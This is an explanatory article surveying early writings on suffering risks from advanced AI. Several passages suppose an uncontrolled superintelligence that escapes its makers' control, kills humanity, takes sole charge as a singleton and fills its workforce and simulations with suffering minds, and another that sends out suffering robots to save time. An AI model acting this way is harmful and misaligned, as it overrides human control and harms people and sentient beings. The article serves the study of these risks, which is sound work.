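# Early catalogues of how AI could cause astronomical suffering

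## The writings, their authors and the terms they use

Between 2011 and about 2018, a handful of writers described how advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering far beyond anything in Earth's history. Brian Tomasik, Nick Bostrom, Lukas Gloor, David Althaus and Kaj Sotala wrote the main texts, most of which are at least partly catalogues of the ways this could happen. They share the claim that a sufficiently powerful AI could create enormous numbers of minds that suffer, for example as its workers, as the inhabitants of its simulations, or as the result of a botched attempt to fill the universe with happy beings. In most of these scenarios, the AI would need only a use for those minds and no reason to spare them, not a wish to hurt them. The authors call this danger a suffering risk (s-risk), meaning the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Because it could happen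 in several ways, they think it is more likely than it looks to someone who considers one scenario at a time.

Nobody has observed any of these routes in operation. The authors argue from analogy (evolution produced pain because pain was useful, and factory farming spread because it was efficient) and from general claims about how a system with goals would behave. Tomasik and Gloor also write from the standpoint of suffering-focused ethics, moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, which explains why they looked for these scenarios while most of their colleagues studied extinction. The routes don't depend on those views, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can accept the whole list and still disagree about what to give up to prevent them.

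### The texts and their readers

Tomasik, an American with a computer science degree, wrote the earliest of the texts while working on search ranking at Microsoft. He had been publishing essays on ethics and animal suffering on his own website for some years. In December 2011 he turned to the far future with *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), arguing that the spread of Earth-based life or machines into space would probably increase total suffering, even if humans kept control of it. He revised the essay until July 2019, with major updates in 2012 and 2013, which is why some later authors cite it as a work of 2013. He wrote chiefly for people who share his wish to reduce suffering, and much of the essay is strategic advice to them. He advises them not to try to stop space colonization, which other people want badly, but to offer to let it go ahead in exchange for safeguards.

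Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, gave the subject only a few passages in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the book for readers interested in the whole problem of how a superintelligent AI might arise and whether anyone could control it. Sotala and Gloor point out in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that it deals mainly with extinction. Later writers took the term mind crime from Bostrom's book, where it means harm to sentient minds inside an AI's own simulations or computations. In his example, an AI simulates human beings in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, puts them in various situations to study human psychology, and then destroys them.

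In 2013 Tomasik left Microsoft and co-founded the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which produced most of the later texts and has since renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). It still used the old name in June 2018, when the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* introduced Sotala as an associate researcher at FRI. He had earlier worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. The change of name causes some confusion because CLR reissued its older texts under the new one, so a report from 2016 can have CLR's name on its title page.

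That report is Gloor (2016), *Suffering-focused AI safety*, number FRI-16-1, from June 2016. It gives an overview of "bad-case scenarios" involving AI and some first suggestions for avoiding them. Gloor wrote for people who already cared about AI safety. Since others were aiming for the best possible outcome, he asked that some people work on the worst ones, especially on fail-safe measures, precautions meant to reduce the suffering that results if control of an AI fails. The original and CLR versions contain the same scenarios, but the original is subtitled "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention", while the CLR version has the milder "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures".

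Althaus and Gloor followed in September 2016 with *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay. They addressed people and organisations who want to shape the long-term future, especially in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) and transhumanism. They thought such people tended to see only two futures, extinction and utopia. The essay adds little to the list of routes to astronomical suffering. Althaus and Gloor were more concerned to explain why their readers neglected the risk, and they blamed wishful thinking, lack of awareness and too little allowance for the unknown. They refer readers to Tomasik's essay and to Sotala and Gloor's paper for the routes themselves. They must have added the reference to the paper later, since it did not exist in 2016; the essay was last edited in August 2019.

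The paper appeared in December 2017 in *Informatica*, a computing journal based in Slovenia. In it, Sotala and Gloor presented the subject to academic readers who knew the literature on extinction. They argued that suffering risks meet the three conditions that make a risk worth working on: the outcome is severe enough, it has a reasonable probability, and people can do something about it. They gave equal space to the possibility that a well-designed AI might prevent suffering that would otherwise occur.

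Tomasik's second essay, on his website Reducing Suffering, covers a single route, the near miss. This is an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds, but with an error that makes the result very bad. Sotala and Gloor call this a "flawed realization". Tomasik must have written at least part of the essay in 2018 or later, because he looks back on internet comments from 2017 and 2018, but the exact date is uncertain. The idea is older; he refers to an explanation of it that Althaus gave in 2014. He wrote for supporters of alignment research, the effort to give AI systems the goals humans want them to have, and warned that more of it could, under some conditions, increase the risk of a near miss.

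Sotala and Gloor's paper is the only one of these texts that went through a journal's peer review; they thank two anonymous reviewers. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book. The rest are self-published, either on Tomasik's own site or on those of FRI and later CLR. The one peer review is weaker outside confirmation than it might seem, because Sotala and Gloor note that their section on outcomes an AI could cause reprints material from Gloor's report of the year before. Althaus commented on their draft, and Tomasik thanks Gloor in the near-miss essay. The appearance of the same route in four of the texts therefore reflects a small circle of people working on an idea together, rather than four separate discoveries.

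### The ideas behind the lists

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It would outdo the best scientists, engineers and military planners. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify.

The authors worry about a superintelligence largely because it might end up in sole charge. Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A world government with real power over every state would be a singleton, and so would a world in which everyone shared the same values and goals. Sotala and Gloor consider neither of these likely soon, and think a singleton is most likely to form through superintelligence. They add that a superintelligence in that position could prevent almost any outcome. It would also be dangerous, because no rival would remain to stop it from causing a bad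 one.

Much of the suffering in the catalogues would be instrumental. Something is instrumental if an agent does or makes it as a means to another goal, as when a traveller buys a train ticket to get somewhere. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which has no interest in human values. Tomasik doubted that it would just kill everyone and leave a universe without life or suffering. He thought a paperclip maximizer clever enough to take over would want to do science, possibly including laboratory experiments on sentient creatures, and would need intelligent robots to run its factories and mines, as well as engineers to design them. Gloor argued more generally that if an AI has goals nobody intended, the harm probably lies much more in what it builds along the way than in what it is trying to maximize.

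Robots and simulations matter here only if they can be sentient, that is, able to have experiences, including suffering. Suppose a program reproduces a mouse's brain in full detail and someone feeds it the nerve signals of a burn. The authors think it possible that this would cause real pain, although there is no mouse. Whether simpler programs could suffer is much less clear. Tomasik was willing to consider reinforcement learners, programs that learn from reward and penalty signals, provided they were self-aware enough. Sotala and Gloor call the requirements for consciousness "a major question mark", and Gloor grants that an AI might build all its machinery in a way that permits no suffering. He expects otherwise because evolution has produced plenty of sentient minds, so some of the easiest ways to build a mind may bring the capacity for suffering with them. He rightly calls this weak support,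 since evolution had only nerve cells to work with and an AI designer would not be so limited. If no software can suffer, most of the routes to astronomical suffering in the catalogues are ruled out, but a few remain, such as the spread of living animals to other planets.

The authors use the word "astronomical" literally because they have space colonization in mind. Gloor expected almost any powerful goal-directed system to expand into space, whether its goal was paperclips or happy people, because more resources help with almost any goal. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's light, as Tomasik observed, and machinery that captured more could run many orders of magnitude more computation than biology does. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star might support 10^25 minds and that humanity might eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If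 one in a trillion of the minds around one such star were in agony, that would be 10^13 minds, more than a thousand times the number of humans now alive. These are estimates of what might be physically possible rather than forecasts, and they assume that minds can exist in software. The argument does not need them to be accurate, because even if each star supported a million times fewer minds, a small unhappy fraction across that many galaxies would still be an enormous number.

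### Three ways of sorting the routes

The three main lists cover much of the same ground but divide it differently. Tomasik sorted mostly by the kind of mind that would suffer. Gloor sorted by how well an AI's makers had controlled its goals. Sotala and Gloor sorted by whether a superintelligence would cause the suffering or prevent it.

| List | Division | Routes under it |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | Wild animals | Terraforming (making other planets habitable); seeding life through the galaxy |
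| | Sentient simulations | Simulations of evolution, of possible organisms, of an AI's own future and of hypothetical wars |
| | Suffering subroutines | Worker agents or internal processes of an AI that suffer while doing their job |
| | Black swans | Sources of suffering that nobody has thought of yet |
| Gloor | Controlled AI | Concern for humans only; punishment of an outgroup; single-minded maximizing without regard for other values; private territories without rules |
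| | Nearly controlled AI | "Miserable creatures", from a faulty description of a good life; "black swans", from errors in an AI's basic reasoning |
| | Uncontrolled AI | Suffering subroutines; simulations of evolution and ancestors; warfare between AIs |
| Sotala and Gloor | Outcomes a superintelligence could prevent | Dystopias that competition and bad incentives produce; technologies that enable cruelty |
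| | Outcomes a superintelligence could cause | Suffering subroutines; mind crime; flawed realization |

The categories in the three lists overlap, so adding up their entries would count the same route more than once. Tomasik's essay gives suffering subroutines their own heading. Gloor puts them under uncontrolled AI, but they also come up under controlled AI, because an AI that faithfully served people who cared only about humans would also ignore their suffering. The 2017 paper reverses much of his scheme. Sotala and Gloor start with the kind of suffering, such as subroutines or mind crime, and then list his failures of control and of values as pathways to it. Tomasik uses "black swans" to mean anything nobody has foreseen, whereas Gloor means the narrower case of an AI that cares about the right beings but reasons badly.

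The two later lists have no close equivalent of Tomasik's first heading and mention wild animals only inside simulations. Tomasik himself suspected that terraforming might prove moot, because he estimated that it would take thousands of years at least, while human-level digital intelligence should take a few hundred at most and does not need habitable planets. His four headings also assume that humans remain in control, and he discusses the paperclip maximizer separately, after them. Gloor organized his whole list around whether humans remain in control. Later work has tended to sort risks by intention instead. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* follows Tobias Baumann's division into incidental, agential (deliberate) and natural risks.

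## How suffering risks differ from extinction risks

Deciding whether suffering is "on an astronomical scale" requires a standard of comparison, which deciding whether humanity has gone extinct does not. Definitions of suffering risks have used two different standards. Sotala and Gloor require the suffering to be severe and to vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Althaus and Gloor, in the current text of their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, use expected future suffering instead. They count events that bring about "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, where "significant" means relative to the future suffering that one should expect and could do something about.

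The two definitions can disagree. Call all the suffering in Earth's history one unit, and suppose that people should expect a million units of future suffering that their choices could affect. Now take an event that would add a thousand units of agony. It would be a thousand times worse than everything since the first animal felt pain, so Sotala and Gloor would call it a suffering risk. But it would raise the expected total by only a tenth of one percent, so Althaus and Gloor might well not. (If distant galaxies held another billion units that nobody here could ever influence, that would change nothing, because they leave such suffering out of the comparison.)

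The newer standard suits people who are setting priorities, since any risk that meets it makes up a large share of the suffering they could prevent. But if a terrible event is almost certain, the expected total of suffering already includes it. Its happening would barely raise that total, so it could fail the standard despite being a catastrophe. Comparing the event's suffering with the whole expected total, instead of measuring how much the event would raise it, would fix this. The older standard is easier to explain, and *S-risks*, a page by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, still uses it.

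### Outcomes worse than extinction

Bostrom sorted risks on a grid by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a death is personal and "terminal", the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and human extinction is global and terminal. His 2013 version also had a "hellish" level of severity, but he gave no examples of it. Sotala and Gloor later added a personal example, someone being tortured for a long time and then killed, and a global one, a "global hellscape".

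To support the idea that some outcomes are worse than extinction, Sotala and Gloor point to the common belief in fates worse than death. They cite a study in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. They grant that these patients were rating the conditions in advance, but add that some people in countries with voluntary euthanasia have chosen to die. This is decent evidence that a person can find their own life worse than death. But members of a civilization can differ about whether their lives are worth living, and in almost any bad future some will be glad to be alive, so Sotala and Gloor needed a way to add up the value of different lives.

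Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately crude measure, in which a predominantly happy life counts as +1, a predominantly unhappy life as −1, and a person who never exists as 0. If 10 billion people are alive and 6 billion of them are unhappy, the sum is −2 billion, which is worse than the 0 of an empty world. Sotala and Gloor call this a net suffering outcome. It may be temporary. If the next generation consists of 10 billion happy people, the running total rises to +8 billion. But if the same six-to-four split continues permanently, the total falls by another 2 billion with every generation. This is a pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

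Their remaining category, an astronomical suffering outcome, can occur even if most people are happy. A fraction of the population is in hellish pain at some point, and the population is so large that this fraction alone suffers far more than Earth ever has. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Sotala gave the example of one galaxy's worth of people in terrible pain alongside 500 galaxies' worth of happy people. If every galaxy holds the same number of people, subtracting the galaxy in pain from the happy ones leaves a net total of plus 499 galaxies.

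Counting people this way ignores the intensity of their experiences. If 51% of people led somewhat miserable lives and 49% were ecstatic, the world would count as a net suffering outcome. Read literally, the category would also include a village of ten with six unhappy residents. Only the astronomical category requires both the severity and the scale in Sotala and Gloor's own definition, so it is the relevant one for the rest of the catalogues.

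The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk by Max Daniel, introduced suffering risks as the worst existential risks, because he defined them as having the largest possible scope and severity. Sotala was more careful on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on whether Earth-originating life loses most of its potential, and Sotala pointed out that "potential" is vague. If it means a civilization in which nobody ever has to suffer, every suffering risk is an existential risk, but on a looser reading only some are.

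Althaus and Gloor give a case that makes the looser reading hard to avoid. In a future with 10^35 happy individuals, an event adds 10^25 unhappy ones, more than 10^15 for every human now alive. If each happy individual counts as +1 and each unhappy one as −1, the event reduces the future's value by only one ten-billionth, so life has not lost most of its potential. The event is therefore a suffering risk but not an existential risk, except in a weak sense. Althaus and Gloor concede in a footnote that the future would be even better if those 10^25 individuals were happy too.

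The example fits Sotala and Gloor's definition better than the one in the essay it comes from. Some effective altruists had told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million times more happiness than suffering. At that ratio, a future with 10^35 happy beings would be expected to contain roughly 10^29 unhappy ones anyway, and 10^25 more would add 0.01 percent. Althaus and Gloor think the ratio is far too optimistic. If they are right, the expected suffering is larger and the extra 10^25 is even less significant. The example probably dates from before the center changed its definition.

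### Who or what has to survive

Suffering risks can arise whether humanity survives or dies out. Althaus and Gloor warn that survival can turn out badly, but they also note that futures in which humans die out could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. There are therefore four kinds of future, depending on whether humanity survives and whether astronomical suffering occurs.

| | Little suffering | Astronomical suffering |
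|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | A flourishing civilization that takes care of all its minds; or an AI that keeps humans as well-treated pets and lets them achieve nothing more | A mostly happy human civilization whose games and factories run on vast numbers of sentient programs in pain |
| Humanity dies out | An asteroid kills everyone; or an AI does, and then builds only machines that cannot feel | An AI kills everyone, then fills its workforce and its simulations with minds that suffer |

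*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, is the source of the pets example, which shows that a future can be an existential catastrophe without extinction or much suffering. The future in the bottom right cell of the table has no humans left, but it may contain more suffering than any other.

Astronomical suffering requires the survival of some powerful optimizing process that keeps turning matter and energy to some end. That process could be either a human civilization or an AI that had got rid of its makers. Suffering risks therefore overlap with extinction risks but are not a subset of them. An asteroid that sterilized the Earth would end the process along with the people, while an AI that killed everyone would itself be the surviving process.

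The difference between suffering risks and extinction risks matters when choosing what to work on. Deflecting an asteroid turns a future with no optimizer into a future with one, for better or worse, whereas preventing an AI takeover replaces one optimizer with another. Althaus and Gloor think that greater global stability plausibly helps both survival and the quality of the future, and that some AI safety work may reduce both dangers. They are more worried about disaster shelters, because survivors might rebuild civilization with worse values and fiercer arms races than people have today.

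### Lottery tickets

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. Each reduction makes it more likely that there will be a future but does little to determine which one. A tiny share of the tickets lead to futures that nearly anyone would call utopias. Others lead to vast happiness with some serious suffering, and the bad ones lead to unprecedented suffering. Tomasik made a similar argument in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, named after Ursula Le Guin's story of a joyful city that depends on the misery of one child.

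Whether to buy depends on how much happiness it takes, by one's own values, to make up for a given amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor call this the normative exchange rate. Write H for the happiness one should expect if humanity survives, S for the suffering, and r for the number of units of happiness needed to counterbalance one unit of suffering. If extinction leaves nothing behind, then lowering its probability by Δp changes the expected value of the future by

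Δp × (H − rS),

which is positive only when H/S is greater than r.

Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. Nine each contain 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, and the tenth contains 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The totals are 1,009 units of happiness and 19 of suffering, a ratio of about 53. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should accept this gamble, even though nine of the ten futures contain more suffering than happiness. So should someone who gives suffering 10 times as much weight as happiness, but not someone who gives it 100 times as much. Althaus and Gloor seem to think the real distribution of futures is roughly like this. They expect more happiness than suffering on average, perhaps quite a bit more, but they are less confident about the median future because most of the expected happiness is in a few unlikely scenarios.

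They never say what the ratio is. They object to a million to one because nobody knows enough about the far future to be so confident. That seems right, but the true figure could still be 3 or 30,000. So the argument settles the matter only for people with extreme exchange rates between happiness and suffering. If no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering, the exchange rate r is infinite and no gamble that includes severe suffering is worth taking.

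The formula also assumes that extinction has a value of exactly zero. That holds for the asteroid, but if an AI kills everyone and goes on to create suffering, the outcome has negative value. Even someone with an infinite exchange rate should want humans to survive if the AI would cause more suffering than humans would, though whether it would is disputed.

These arguments have led to conflicting advice about space colonization. Tomasik would accept colonization in return for safeguards. Phil Torres argued that it would lead to catastrophic wars and, according to the blog essay *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), concluded that every second of delay is "immensely desirable". Bostrom, by contrast, had estimated that each second of delay loses about 10^14 potential lives. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that planners should take suffering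 risks into account but rejects his picture of war as largely flawed. It warns that such scepticism about colonization could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom had proposed that people who want to act in humanity's interest should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb maxipok. Sotala and Gloor objected that in practice people think only of extinction, and forget that a catastrophe can have negative value, not just zero value. They did not claim to refute the rule, which already covers a hellish future because such a future surely counts as an existential catastrophe.

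Maxipok divides futures into OK outcomes and catastrophes, and ignores differences within each group. The future with 10^25 unhappy beings is OK by Bostrom's definition, so the rule gives nobody a reason to help them. Extinction and a global hellscape are both catastrophes, so replacing the hellscape with extinction would not count as an improvement under maxipok.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a related objection that doesn't rely on suffering. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% less valuable. The maxipok rule favours the government, even though the expected value of the future is 99% of its full value without the government and only 95% with it. Forethought argues that the rule would be safe if futures fell into two tight clusters, one near zero value and one very good,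 and gives reasons to doubt that they do. A third cluster of futures, with value far below zero, would be another reason to doubt the rule.

Under maximin, an older principle, one should choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom dismissed it because he took the worst case to be extinction, and if people have to act as though extinction is coming, they may as well enjoy the time they have left. Sotala and Gloor replied that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so following maximin would mean trying to prevent those, which in practice might not differ much from following maxipok.

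They are right about Bostrom's argument, but that is a thin defence of the principle. Maximin takes no account of probability. If some hellish outcome remains possible whatever anyone does, however improbable, then every action has much the same worst case and the principle can't choose between them. It would not even favour an action that made the outcome a thousand times less likely. What Sotala and Gloor need is the more modest point that very bad outcomes belong in the expected-value calculation with a large minus sign. (They do allow that there may be other reasons to reject maximin.)

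### How different moral views rank the outcomes

Sotala and Gloor think nearly every plausible moral view gives some reason to avoid suffering risks. The views differ on which tradeoffs are acceptable to avoid them.

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, so for them 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. They would dislike Sotala's galaxy in pain, but could accept it in exchange for the 500 happy ones. They could also accept a miserable era if a long enough happy one followed. Sotala and Gloor say that classical utilitarians would reject a pan-generational net suffering outcome under all circumstances, which is true as long as each life counts as plus or minus one. People who value satisfied preferences or human flourishing would often rank these outcomes the same way, since a mind in agony has little of either.

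Rights-based views offer a more direct objection. If people or animals have a right to decent treatment, creating minds that suffer horribly violates it, and a mind that cannot escape its suffering has also lost its autonomy. Sotala and Gloor do not rank the three outcomes under these views, but a strict defender of rights would presumably object to the one galaxy almost as much as to a net suffering outcome, because a happy majority elsewhere doesn't cancel a violation.

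Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If this priority is strong enough and covers every mind in the universe, rescuing a galaxy of minds in pain comes before creating any number of comfortable lives.

Suffering-focused views go further, for several reasons. Some think helping people who already exist matters more than creating new happy people, so relieving a million people in pain takes priority over creating ten million happy ones. Others think no amount of pleasure can make up for torture. Gloor has defended a third view, with Buddhist and Epicurean roots, that happiness is the absence of suffering, so filling an empty universe with bliss would not improve it. On the last two views, Sotala's 501 galaxies are worse than no galaxies.

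Sotala and Gloor admit that the idea that adding new people is neutral has a technical problem. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has described how hard it is to build an acceptable theory around it. Some philosophers avoid this problem, but only by holding that a new life is at best neutral, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desires.

### Objections to giving suffering priority

Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), argued against the view that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering, with happiness counting for little or nothing. Its versions have implications that few people will accept. If happiness counts for nothing, it doesn't matter whether a utopia without suffering is reduced to a life of muzak and potatoes. If happiness only breaks ties, one would have to wreck that utopia to stop a single resident from pricking a thumb on a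 rose thorn.

A natural fallback is a threshold view, on which happiness can outweigh pinpricks but not agony on the scale of Auschwitz. Ord responds by imagining a thousand intensities of pain, from a pinprick to agony, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each step makes the pain at most twice as bad, then agony is at most 2^1000 times as bad as a pinprick, which is enormous but finite. So if some finite amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, a larger finite amount outweighs the agony. To reject this conclusion, one has to claim either that a barely noticeable increase in pain at some point makes things infinitely worse, or that extra happiness at some point stops adding value. Ord finds this very unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting it.

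The remaining version is the mildest, and uses an ordinary exchange rate above 1, so a unit of suffering counts for more than a unit of happiness. Ord calls it incoherent because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. A video by Benthamite on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes one. It defines a unit of happiness as the happiest brain that could be built from a given number of particles, and a unit of suffering as the most miserable brain that could be built from the same number. This answers the charge of incoherence by giving "two units of happiness for one of suffering" a meaning, but it leaves open why equal amounts of matter should produce equal amounts of feeling.

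Ord's main argument is harder to answer. People constantly accept some suffering for something better, as when they sit through the end of a good film while hungry. Suppose everyone wants to take on 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. Anyone who thinks one unit of suffering outweighs two of happiness has to say that this is wrong and that others ought to prevent it, although it leaves everybody better off. This seems a very strong objection to negative utilitarianism. But the people who suffer in Ord's example also benefit, while those in pain in Sotala's galaxy example get nothing in return. Karl Popper, to whom Ord traces negative utilitarianism, objected especially to outweighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Someone could accept such trade-offs within a person's own life, reject them between different beings, and still have a reason to put suffering risks first.

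The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies we ought to destroy the world if possible, since this would end all suffering. R. N. Smart published it in English in 1958, and Ord repeats it. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. Suppose the world contains 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. Someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with new beings, possibly sentient machines, who would have 200 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. A traditional utilitarian should approve because the balance would rise from 80 to 150, but a negative utilitarian should object because suffering would increase. Knutsson concludes that the objection is no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. His reply doesn't answer people who think both theories are wrong about killing,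 and he doesn't claim that it does.

The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes Gustafsson, who wrote a paper against negative utilitarianism, as accepting that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) faulted Ord for making strong claims without caveats or references to published work that challenges them. For example, Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson's later paper mentions at least one who came close, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who held in 1955 that some evils are too great for any good to counterbalance.

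Suffering risks can be worth working on even if none of these disputes is resolved in favour of negative utilitarianism. Ord himself thinks it perfectly reasonable for a classical utilitarian to focus on suffering wherever relieving it does more good than promoting happiness. 80,000 Hours counts fewer than 50 people working on suffering risks, so a classical utilitarian might well decide that one more person would do more good there than on extinction risks, provided she thought suffering risks likely enough. Their likelihood depends on how plausible the individual routes are.

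## Suffering in an AI's workers and subprocesses

In all three catalogues, suffering subroutines are an AI's own workers and internal processes, so the argument for expecting them depends on how an AI would do its work.

### Workers and internal processes

In programming, a subroutine is a set of instructions for one task, such as calculating the area of a circle from its radius. In Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines*, Tomasik uses the word for almost any part of a larger system that takes inputs and produces outputs. Football players in a match and branches of a government both count. People who talk about suffering subroutines usually mean parts that are too simple to speak up for themselves, and Tomasik's typical examples are farmed silkworms and the computations in Google's data centers.

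The term therefore covers both whole agents and pieces of a mind. A mining robot that sees, plans and learns to avoid damage is a whole agent, much like an animal, and an AI might build billions of them. A process that sorts a list inside the robot's software is only a piece of a mind. So is a group of artificial neurons whose signal to turn left is overridden by another group's signal to turn right. Sotala and Gloor wrote mainly about whole agents, with or without bodies, while Tomasik also worried about the pieces.

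Tomasik argues that a mind could have conscious parts without noticing them, so the fact that people notice no suffering in the parts of their own brains doesn't show that such parts feel nothing. He uses a well-known thought experiment in which the citizens of China use telephones to reproduce the signals between the neurons of a single brain. Anyone who thinks that the right pattern of signals is enough for consciousness should accept that this giant brain has experiences. But it would have no access to the citizens' experiences, and it could be happy while they were all tired and miserable. The thought experiment gives no positive reason to think that the parts of an ordinary brain are conscious, though, because we already knew that the citizens were.

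Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) adds a medical case involving midazolam, a sedative that blocks the formation of memories and that some doctors use for endoscopies. In a survey, German doctors said that patients on the drug moaned and sometimes screamed, and most of the doctors reported fierce defensive movements or having to hold patients down. Most patients remembered nothing. The case is good evidence that pain can occur without being reported later, but it involves whole people, so it tells us little about pain in parts of people.

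The distinction between workers and subprocesses affects what anyone could do about their suffering. An AI that cared about suffering might give its robots painless minds, but it could hardly avoid having internal processes, because every computation has them. Tomasik suggests that a utopia of blissful simulated people might contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, since brains like ours have more sophisticated parts than factory machinery does. Tomasik is undecided about how much such parts matter. If they matter a lot, the total amount of computation might predict future suffering better than the humaneness of whoever is in charge. If they matter enormously, giving an AI good values would do little to reduce their suffering unless those values led it to compute less. The usual case for worrying about an AI's goals is much stronger for whole agents than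 for subprocesses.

### From useful pain to suffering workers

Sotala and Gloor make the argument for whole agents in a few paragraphs. It has five steps:

1. Pain exists because it guides behaviour.
2. Evolution's use of pain suggests that pain may be the simplest way to do this.
3. A superintelligence would build its workers in whatever way best served its goals.
4. If it were indifferent to suffering, it would have no reason to avoid painful designs.
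5. The workers would really suffer.

The claim that pain guides behaviour is hard to dispute. Sotala and Gloor cite a U.S. National Research Council committee which argued that people should regard all vertebrates as capable of pain, and a capacity so widespread presumably serves a function.

It is much less clear that pain is the simplest way to do that job. Evolution can only modify what already exists, and it can't give an animal instructions. A rabbit's hunger, fear and urge to mate all compete to control its behavior, so an injury has to feel bad enough to interrupt them. The designer of a drilling robot could write a rule that stops the drill when the motor gets too hot. But such rules only cover dangers the designer foresaw, and a robot on an unfamiliar planet would have to learn about others for itself.

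Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, thinks suffering could be useful for this kind of learning. His paper *Artificial Suffering* (2021) says that suffering will become commercially attractive as soon as it helps AI systems learn faster. It might do so by giving a system a motive that works across many kinds of task and that the system can't switch off. He offers no experiment in which this happens. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a critical summary of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he argues only superficially that consciousness is efficient, though much of his case depends on that claim.

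The claim that a superintelligence would build whatever works best is also in tension with the appeal to evolution, because the better the designer, the less we can infer about its choices from what evolution produced.

A superintelligence might use a painful design to save time, even if it counts suffering as bad. Sotala and Gloor imagine one with classical utilitarian goals that accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. At that rate, spending a day looking for a painless robot design would lose almost 10^19 potential lives, so the AI might send out robots that suffer. This scenario assumes that the painful design is ready first, but a superintelligence might find a painless one in minutes.

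Sotala and Gloor seem right that no moral concern would restrain a truly indifferent AI. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with each other, and an AI in sole charge would have no such need. But it could have selfish reasons to limit its workers' pain. Metzinger describes pain as fixing attention on the painful state and reducing control over it, which sounds like a handicap in a worker. An efficient AI might therefore want pain to be brief and rare, but with enough workers, even that could add up to more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

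### Whether the signals would hurt

The last step in the argument is the claim that an AI's workers and subprocesses would really suffer. Tomasik's 2014 paper is the most careful early attempt to defend a similar claim, and it applies the argument to programs that already existed.

His subject is reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number, called a reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. A common version works from a prediction error:

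δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the future reward that the program predicted from its previous situation, r is the reward it has just received, and V(s′) is its prediction from the new situation. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot predicts a future reward of 10. It takes a step, damages a wheel, receives −2, and then predicts 6. With γ at 0.99, δ is −2 + 5.94 − 10, or about −6. The step was much worse than predicted, so the robot becomes less likely to repeat it.

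Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain track the same quantity that reinforcement learners use. Tomasik concludes that these programs share something with animals that, unlike the ability to do arithmetic, is closely tied to welfare. He also argues that sentience comes in degrees. If it were all-or-nothing, then at some point in evolution two completely unconscious parents had a fully conscious child, which seems absurd given how little one generation differs from the next. He therefore gives present-day reinforcement learners a very small but nonzero moral weight.

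Tomasik guessed that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than a reinforcement learner for each update of its behaviour, though he admitted that he made the number up. Because a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly needs for one, he thought the learning programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

To show how little some theories of consciousness require, Tomasik describes a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. The robot broadcasts whichever reading is furthest from normal to the rest of its program. This roughly satisfies global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Tomasik concludes that the robot is marginally sentient. Someone else could just as reasonably conclude that the rough version of the theory leaves out whatever makes a brain conscious.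 The robot could therefore lack sentience entirely, even if sentience comes in degrees among animals.

The disagreement extends beyond robots to what consciousness is. Tomasik thinks that "conscious" is a category people apply to physical processes, much as they apply "table" to objects. A boulder on a beach is slightly table-like, and more so if someone adds a tablecloth and salt shakers, but there is no further fact about whether it is really a table. He thinks that whether a simple learner suffers is a similar question, which we answer partly by deciding what we care about. Most people think there is a fact about whether something hurts, so they can interpret his small moral weights only as small probabilities that the learner suffers.

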